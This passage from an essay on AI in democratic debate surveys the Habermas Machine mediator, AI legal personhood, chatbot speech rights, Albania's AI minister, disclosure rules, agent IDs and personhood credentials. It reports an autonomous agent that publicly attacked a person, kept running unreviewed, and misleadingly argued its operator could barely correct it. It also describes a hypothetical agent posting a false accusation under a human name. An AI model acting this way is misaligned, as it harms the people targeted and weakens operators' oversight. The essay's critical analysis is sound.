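AI can also take part in a debate without taking either side. A team at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. One language model drafts a set of statements (for example, 32) that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members see the leading statements, vote on them and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the winning statement, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

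The original experiments, published in Science in 2024, involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This lead was modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine had a greater advantage in speed, taking seconds where a human took minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion than before, and the team found similar results with a sample chosen to represent the British population.

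The machine's first statements reflected the majority and minority roughly in proportion to their size, but after the criticisms it gave the minority too much weight. Some people would welcome that as a protection for minorities, but the members of a group should at least know about it. An agreed statement can also be wrong. If everyone in the town's group believed the story about the councillor, a mediator that worked only from their opinions could include it in the agreed statement.

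Tessler and colleagues work mainly for the company that built the Habermas Machine, and they acknowledge that people may find it hard to trust a system whose reasoning they cannot see. *Position*, a paper by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, argues that AI could make deliberation possible for far more people than the 50 to 200 who typically attend a citizens' assembly. It proposes that AI summarise, translate and moderate, while citizens make the judgments. It also warns that models tend to flatter their users and to leave minority views out of summaries, the opposite of the Habermas Machine's fault.

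A mediator of this kind avoids many of the problems with AI speakers. Participants know it is a machine, it doesn't claim to have suffered, and they can reject what it writes before anyone treats it as their view. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about an agent that enters a debate uninvited and argues for a side.

### An unanswerable AI or a hidden human

In most of these cases, people chose to deceive and used AI to conceal their role. The Zurich researchers approved every false identity, and a user who had learned their names could have asked them to justify it. Somebody chose to send the messages to the Californian regulator. On Moltbook, humans probably prompted much of what frightened the public. AI made the deception easier and, on Reddit, more persuasive.

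The attack on Shambaugh comes closest to harm by an AI that no one can answer for. If he is right that the agent acted by itself, no human chose him as a target, and even an operator who gave their name could not have explained why the agent did. But the operator could have explained why the agent was free to publish without review and why it was still running six days later. The agent wrongly argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond changing its instructions, when the operator could also switch it off.

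Knowing who is responsible for an AI does not prevent harm. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, insulted Polish politicians, including the prime minister. Everyone knew which company owned Grok, so the case could go to the European Commission, as Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) recounts, but people had already read the posts. The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments also made false claims, although participants knew it was an AI.

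None of these AI systems was a legal person, so legal status caused none of the harm. But it might help companies avoid responsibility for what their chatbots say, as Air Canada tried to do. The airline's chatbot told a passenger flying to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own conduct, according to Index on Censorship. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

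If a statute had made the chatbot a person, the airline's argument would have been much stronger. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist's article that discusses the attack on Shambaugh, calls this danger "responsibility laundering". If the agent in that case had been a legal person, Shambaugh could have sued it, but it had no known money, and its operator would have had an excuse. A rule requiring the agent to have a named owner would have helped him more.

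At the panel Keith reports, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told companies that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company", which fits the Air Canada case. Other panellists warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model or when nobody intended the harm. The agent that attacked Shambaugh combined open-source software with models from several companies, and the person who ran it is still anonymous.

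## Whether legal personhood would bring political rights and offices

None of the AI systems in these cases had a legal right to speak. Hoel and Aguirre fear that personhood would give them one, because they expect each right given to an AI to lead to the next. Advocates answer that a legislature can give an AI only the rights to own property and make contracts. The best historical test is American companies, which began with roughly the rights that advocates want for AI and now spend money on elections.

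### From a college charter to election advertising

In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) writes that early American business companies had only the powers their charters gave them. Today companies can claim rights to free speech and religious freedom. The table lists the main Supreme Court cases in this expansion of rights.

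| Case | What companies gained | Did the judges rely on the humans behind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809) | Access to federal courts | Yes, they looked at where the members were citizens |
| *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) | Protection against states rewriting their charters | Partly, since the charter protected what donors had given |
| *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) | Equal protection of the laws | Unclear, since the chief justice announced the point without reasons |
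| *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) | Spending on referendum campaigns | Hardly, since they stressed the public's interest in hearing the speech |
| *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | Unlimited independent spending on elections | Partly, since they called companies associations of citizens but also stressed what voters could hear |
| *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) | Religious exemptions for some family-owned firms | Yes, they protected the owners' beliefs |

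This history partly supports the fear of a slippery slope. Judges, not legislatures, gave companies the right to spend freely on elections, and struck down laws that restricted it. But this took almost two centuries, and companies never gained some other rights. They have no constitutional right to vote, and they can't refuse to hand over documents on the ground that the contents would incriminate them.

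The judges' reasons matter more for AI than the pace. In *Hobby Lobby* the majority wrote that companies, apart from the humans who own, run and work for them, "cannot do anything at all", but an AI-run company could do a great deal without them. In *Citizens United* the majority trusted shareholders to object if managers misused the company's money for politics. A company with no human members, such as Bayern described, has no shareholders to object, so a judge might deny it rights that earlier judges derived from a company's members. The reasoning in *Bellotti* would still support its right to run political advertisements, because voters can learn something from an advertisement whoever paid for it. That right worries opponents most, and it depends less than the others on the company having any humans in it.

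### What judges look for in a legal person

In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) studied 53 American decisions, the earliest from 1809, about whether an artificial entity was a legal person. Judges cited a statute in 47% of them and the entity's ability to sue and be sued in 40%. They mentioned autonomy in 2%. Intelligence and awareness, which scholars of AI personhood discuss at length, played no part. Some judges asked whether the entity was made up of individuals, which is true of a company but not of an AI. Banteka concludes that the case law does not support AI personhood and should make legislators hesitate.

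On this evidence, an AI is unlikely to win personhood in court by showing intelligence, and a legislature would have to act first. Banteka found that judges often reason in a circle, treating the right to sue, own property or make contracts as evidence that something is a person, although those rights follow from being a person. If a legislature gave an AI only those rights, a later judge could treat them as evidence of personhood, so the step to fuller personhood might be easier. The legislature could reduce this risk by writing into the statute that the status implies nothing further. Banteka's percentages also measure how often judges mentioned a condition, not how much it mattered. And a court can call something a person so that it can collect a debt without giving it political rights.

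### Developers as guardians

Ehrett, a former Senate lawyer, expects AI personhood to have four consequences: less liability for AI companies, more political power for them, fewer human relationships, and harsher attitudes towards people with intellectual disabilities. The argument about political power is the most useful here, because it doesn't require the AI to want anything.

Ehrett describes two ways judges could reach AI personhood. They could treat an AI's output as the speech of the company that owns it. A developer could then fill the internet with its own political views and claim the protection of *Citizens United*. Or they could recognise the AI itself as a legal person, as lawyers asked courts to do for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has raised the possibility that a sentient AI might have freedom of speech and association. But an AI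 can't exist outside somebody's hardware, so Ehrett thinks its developer would become its guardian and speak for its interests in politics. The companies would gain influence either way, and they have far more money to spend arguing for personhood than the chimpanzees' lawyers had.

The worry about disability is less convincing for the limited status that most advocates propose. Ehrett fears that if AI systems became persons by doing well on intelligence tests, society would think less of humans who do badly on them. Companies are registered without any test of intelligence, so a status modelled on the company would not need one.

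### The chatbot case that ended without an answer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which owns the service, and Google. The companies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims.

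In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men whom a state had forbidden to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which posts are hateful.

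Conway added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. She cited a 1983 case about a talking cat, whose owners had complained that its freedom of speech had been violated. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, and points out that the defendants were companies with speech rights of their own. He also thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the only real uncertainty is who is speaking.

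Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and a free-speech group supported the request, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No appeals court decided the point. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit for good cause. The companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers did not disclose, according to the Associated Press (2026).

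### Whose speech is it?

The case for protecting AI output rests mainly on the people who read it. The digital rights group EFF (2025) warned in connection with the Garcia case that if chatbots had no protection, a government could ban those that criticised it. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* adds that fear of lawsuits could also limit what chatbots say. In 1988 two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that a printed guide said were safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because authors who feared such claims might stop writing about anything risky. FIRE thinks AI developers would react more strongly than publishers, since they cannot check each answer in advance and might block whole subjects instead.

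Peter Salib (2024), who later helped to devise the A-corp, disagrees. He argues that nobody communicates when a system such as ChatGPT produces text. In his view, the model has no speech rights, and neither its developer nor its user is saying what it writes. He is concerned with safety laws, which would have to stop models from explaining, for example, how to make a biological weapon. He would place AI output in categories of expression that the First Amendment protects less strongly, so that courts would review such laws more leniently.

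A Lawfare article replies that developers guide what their models write by choosing the data and adding training, much as a newspaper's owners set its editorial line. The comparison is convincing if a company deliberately trains a model to support one party, but much weaker for an answer about mushrooms that nobody at the company foresaw.

Becca Branum, a free-speech lawyer, proposes in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026) that courts ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether there is a good enough reason for it, rather than choose between full protection and none. This seems the better approach, and it doesn't require the machine to have rights. A ban on chatbots that criticise the president would deprive millions of readers of political argument, while a rule that a chatbot must stop role-playing when a child mentions suicide would deprive readers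 of very little.

Salib's position also shows that someone can favour property rights for AI and still deny that its output is protected speech. The two would be harder to separate in practice, because the human owners of an A-corp could read and approve an advertisement its AI had written, then publish it as their own speech, which *Citizens United* would protect.

Two Californian rulings in 2026 gave regulators more room to act, though neither concerned a chatbot. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that in June a state judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the design of their platforms, not what people had posted, had harmed a child. In August a federal judge, Edward Davila, refused to block a law that restricts addictive feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he reasoned that the feeds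 promote users' speech and not the platforms' own. That reasoning would be difficult to apply to a chatbot, which writes new text. The next test may come from a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that in October she was disputing OpenAI's free-speech defence in federal court.

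### Donating, lobbying and suing critics

Suppose Delaware creates its Artificial Intelligence Companies, and the AI manager of one decides that a senator who wants stricter AI laws is bad for business. Federal law forbids companies to contribute to federal candidates, but the company could spend as much as it liked on advertisements against the senator, provided it did not coordinate them with an opponent's campaign. It could also give to a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for such advertising. The law forbids foreign nationals to direct this spending, but an AI has no nationality. Unless the human owner had kept control over political payments, the AI could presumably make them without asking.

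Lobbying might be even easier. The federal disclosure law defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials. An AI agent that wrote to every senator's office would probably not fit the definition, so a company that lobbied only through AI agents might not have to register. Congress could close this gap with a small amendment.

The company could also sue a journalist for defamation. It would generally need a human lawyer to appear in court, and judges can penalise lawyers who bring baseless claims. If the company was a public figure, it would also have to show that the journalist knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. These rules would defeat many bad lawsuits, but an AI could draft complaints much faster than a law firm can, and the journalist would have to pay for a defence before a court dismissed them.

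As Hoel warned, an AI-run company would have most of a company's political rights from its first day, without anyone needing to extend AI personhood step by step. A slippery slope better describes what might happen to an AI that held rights directly.

Voting is the political right most consistently reserved for humans, though there are exceptions. A few Delaware towns have let companies that own property vote in local elections. In Newark, one manager cast 31 votes in a 2018 referendum, one for each company he controlled, before the city ended the practice. Under such a rule, someone with a thousand AI-run companies could cast many more.

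### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped citizens find documents on the government's website. The state's information agency developed it with Microsoft. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress.

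Diella's title of minister has a weak legal basis. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which means they must be adult citizens. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating a virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella on the same terms as the human ministers. Rama or another human official would still have to sign any decision that binds the state. Opposition members called the appointment unconstitutional and protested loudly when the government played a speech by Diella in parliament.

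In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each of his party's members of parliament. In December anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the information agency and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicions concerned the officials and not Diella's decisions, but they expose a flaw in Rama's promise, because the people who choose the software's data and criteria can take bribes even though the software can't. Early in 2026 Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, went to court to stop the government using them, because she had agreed only to their use for the website assistant.

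### Two candidates and their chatbots

Two men have asked voters to elect them as representatives of an AI. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton in July 2024 as "AI Steve". Residents would discuss policy with a chatbot, and Endacott would attend Parliament and vote as they wished. He received 179 votes. The same summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC, built on ChatGPT, make the decisions. Wyoming's chief election official objected that only a qualified voter may run. Local officials accepted Miller as the candidate, and he lost the primary.

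Political accountability depends on who authorised a decision, who has to explain it, and whom voters or their representatives can remove. Albanians elected Rama's party, and parliament approved his cabinet, so he has authority for what Diella does. Parliament can remove him. Explaining the decisions is harder. If a building firm loses a contract on Diella's advice, members of parliament can question Rama, but he may not know why the system recommended another bid.

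Miller would have been less accountable than Endacott. Cheyenne's voters could have voted him out, but whenever they asked him to justify a decision, he could have answered that VIC had made it. Endacott would at least have had to explain how he had worked out what residents wanted.

An AI allowed to hold office in its own right might gain authority by winning an election, but it would be as hard to question or punish as any other AI agent. If an AI-run company spent money on campaigns, a human owner could explain the spending, but the voters it influenced could not remove the owner or the AI. Voters already lack that power over ordinary companies, but shareholders can dismiss those companies' executives and reporters can question them.

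### The argument among the AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much power people should give to AI. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. All three companies compete for the same customers, which gives all of these people a commercial interest in the debate.

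Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's distinction is sound, but many public decisions fall on both sides of it. Ranking bids for a public contract is as much a task as driving, but a builder who loses the contract has not agreed to let software decide, whereas the passenger in a driverless car has chosen the destination. A government could let an AI rank the bids and require a named official to choose the winner and defend the choice. That would satisfy all three tests as long as the official was willing to reject the AI's ranking. An official who routinely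 approved the rankings without reading them would have handed the decision to the AI, even though no parliament had voted to do so.

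## Labels, registers and proof of being human

An official who approves an AI's ranking is at least a named human whom a parliament can question. Readers of an online forum often have no such person to question. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed three ways to help them without making AI a person. A law can require AI systems to disclose what they are, a register can tie each agent to the human or company behind it, and a credential can let people prove that they are human without giving their names. The false accusation against the councillor is a good test of all three, because the campaign group's agent posted it under a human name two days before the vote.

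### A duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, who put AI systems on the market or into service, to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Those whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to add these marks, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Deployers, who use AI systems under their own authority, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

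The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that AI agents should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. That would give readers the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want, without a company register. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself requires only disclosure that the system is AI, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that agents need not disclose whom they act for.

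If the town with the swimming pool were in Ireland, the guidelines would apply as follows. The agent's provider should have designed it to introduce itself as an AI working for the campaign group. The group should also have labelled the post, since an accusation against a councillor before a vote is a matter of public interest. It could have omitted the label only if a human had reviewed the text and checked its facts, and a person or organisation had taken legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission wants their contact details to be easy to find. This exception would help readers more than the label would, because they would have someone to question.

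The rules also leave gaps. A resident who ran the agent as a hobby would not have to label its posts, because the Act exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A message to a small private chat group does not count as published. The forum would have no duty under Article 50 to check for labels, since a platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and this exemption might have covered the Zurich researchers' accounts on Reddit.

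A group willing to invent a bribe may not worry much about a labelling rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses the limit is the lower of the two. If the group had hired a marketing firm with a turnover of €200,000 to run the agent, the firm would risk a fine of at most €6,000.

Since 2019, a narrower law in California has forbidden people to use a bot to mislead others about its being artificial in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. The law might cover the vote on the pool, but a prosecutor would have to show that the group meant to deceive, which the group could deny if it had only told its agent to win the vote.

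Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also give users they know are children a reminder at least every three hours. The law does not apply to agents that post on forums, and it addresses only part of the problem of companionship, since many people become attached to chatbots they know are software.

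### Whether labels work

It is too early to say how well companies are complying with Article 50. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. TikTok says that more than 3 billion videos on its platform carry an AI label, but this figure does not show how many AI videos have none. In 2025, before the EU's rules applied, the news site Indicator uploaded about 500 AI-generated images and videos to large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Text is probably harder to label reliably, because anyone can reword it.

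Even an accurate label has a limited effect on readers. In experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe it or want to share it, but the effect was only a third as large as that of the label "false". The "AI-generated" label also made people trust true headlines less. A label might therefore have made residents slightly more doubtful about the bribe, but it would also have made them doubt an agent that had correctly spotted that the repair bill was counted twice.

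Labels may do even less to weaken an argument. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than 90% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much they changed their minds. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments also changed their views, even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

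One possible explanation is that readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, labels should work better against a claim to have witnessed a bribe than against a misleading case for selling the pool. Neither study told participants whom the AI was working for, and residents might have reacted much more strongly to a label that named the campaign group.

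### An identifier for every agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and could link to information such as safety test results, past incidents, and any agents the instance had created. Identifying the model alone would not be enough because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, two agents from the same release share the same hash (a digital fingerprint of the model's weights), even if one is booking flights and the other is spreading rumours.

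Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to defraud people, and it creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the internet addresses instead, so in this case the IDs would mainly save time.

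In the town, the forum would store the agent's ID with the post. The ID might not name the campaign group, because Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. The company that ran the agent would know its customer, and the councillor could ask a court to make the company reveal the name, but residents who had to vote in two days would learn it too late. An ID that names the principal immediately is therefore much more useful for public debate.

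An ID can also be misleading, because somebody could forge one or attach another agent's genuine ID to their own agent. Digital signatures would prevent much of this, but if the campaign group stole an ID, residents might blame an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore say investigators should not rely on IDs alone.

The group could also avoid the system by running an agent on its own computer, where no company would issue an ID. Chan and colleagues leave this problem largely open. They suggest a free automated service for issuing IDs, like the one that issues security certificates to websites. This would help honest users, but it would not force dishonest users to get an ID. A volunteer could also copy the agent's text and post it by hand.

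A forum also has to know that an account belongs to an agent before it can ask for the agent's ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a business could easily require IDs if it dealt only with agents, but less easily if it also dealt with others. A bank could set up a separate channel for agents, but a forum that did the same would still have agents posing as humans in the human channel.

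Technical standards are at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that nobody could yet tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agents' identity and authorisation in early 2026.

IDs could also expose the people who use agents. If an agent ran for months under one ID, websites could compare their records of it and learn a lot about its owner, much as they do now with cookies. A government could force an AI company to reveal who was behind an agent that had criticised the government. Political campaigners might try to influence what a voter's AI assistant told her. Because of such risks, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact humans. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with tighter limits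 on how much they could do.

### A credential for humans

The forum could ask humans to prove they are human instead of trying to spot agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without collecting names. The paper uses "person" to mean a human being and takes no position on legal personhood for AI.

A resident would first apply to an issuer, such as a government office, which would check that she was human and had not already received a credential from it. The check would depend at some point on the physical world, for example on a passport she had collected in person, because an AI cannot turn up at an office. She would keep the credential on her phone. When she joined the forum, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum would learn only that she held a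 valid credential and had not used it there before. She would appear there under a pseudonym that worked on no other site. Even if the forum and the issuer pooled their records, they could not use the credential to connect her posts to her name.

This would be most useful against crowds of fake accounts. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as human, and each issuer would give a person only one credential. If the forum accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, a campaign group with ten members could open at most 30 accounts, unless it obtained other people's credentials. The limit would apply even to accounts that only reposted human writing, which labels for AI-generated text would miss. The forum could also ban a member who broke its rules without worrying that she would return under endless new names.

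A credential would do little about a single false post. One member of the group could open an account and let the agent use it. Adler and colleagues accept that this would happen, but reply that a lie spreads less without other accounts to amplify it. That is a good answer to fake popularity, but the accusation needed only one post that looked like a neighbour's. The credential would also conceal the member's name, so residents could not confront her and the councillor could not sue her. She could be sanctioned without being identified, but that is only part of accountability.

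Adler and colleagues also suggest credentials for agents that disclose that they are AI. An agent could show that a real person vouches for it, and if the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents. They expect people with honest agents to do this voluntarily, which would make the remaining agents look suspicious. A forum could go further and require every account to present either a human's credential or an agent's ID that names its principal. An undeclared agent could then get in only by using a human's credential, and that person would risk a ban.

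The largest system of this general kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. It reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and about 12 million verified people by spring 2025. Sam Altman co-founded the company that developed it. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, which Altman runs. The paper does not endorse World, and the system it proposes doesn't require biometrics. But it's uncomfortable that Altman has an interest in selling proof of being human when OpenAI's products make humans harder to recognise online.

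### Who would be left out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find a credential especially hard to get or keep. They reply that issuers could accept other evidence, and that sites should ask for credentials only for extra features. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and some of them might find a credential easier to get. This is plausible, but a forum that hid unverified users' posts would in practice exclude people without credentials, even if it called verification optional.

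The loss of anonymity depends partly on what people believe. A resident who wants to expose her employer but doesn't understand the cryptography may stay silent for fear of being traced. If she posts without a credential, readers may assume she is a bot. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics. The designers' best reply is that platforms overwhelmed by AI accounts might otherwise demand passports or video checks, which reveal far more. This argument is strong for sites that already check identity, but much weaker for a small forum that currently requires no proof of identity.

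People could also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems. Fraudulently registered accounts are already traded, in a market worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year by one estimate. Strict limits on each credential would discourage people from selling it, since they would use up their own access. Issuers could also regularly make holders prove their identity again. But frequent checks would be hardest on people who are less comfortable with technology, including many older people, who are also common targets of AI scams.

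Leibo and colleagues worry that if poor people often sold their credentials to rich AIs, others might start to doubt that any poor person online was who they seemed to be. If checking became too difficult or expensive, some people might trust only those they had met in person, such as former schoolmates, and a small elite could come to be seen as more authentic than everyone else.

They also fear that proof of being human could become too important. They imagine a society where people must pass a biometric check to vote, use a bank account, sign a document or even have a secure conversation. A person's standing as a community leader, an artist or a trustworthy friend might then matter less than whether a scanner recognised them. The argument draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's work on how one social good, such as money or religious office, can come to dominate the others.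 People might also have to approve so many requests from their own AI agents that they stopped reading them, which would defeat the purpose of the checks.

Adler and colleagues point out that credentials need not use biometrics, but that answers only part of this worry, because a check based on passports could become just as dominant. A better safeguard would be to limit where anyone may demand a credential. The town could require one for an online poll about the pool, where one person might otherwise vote a hundred times, and still let anyone who came to the public meeting speak without one.
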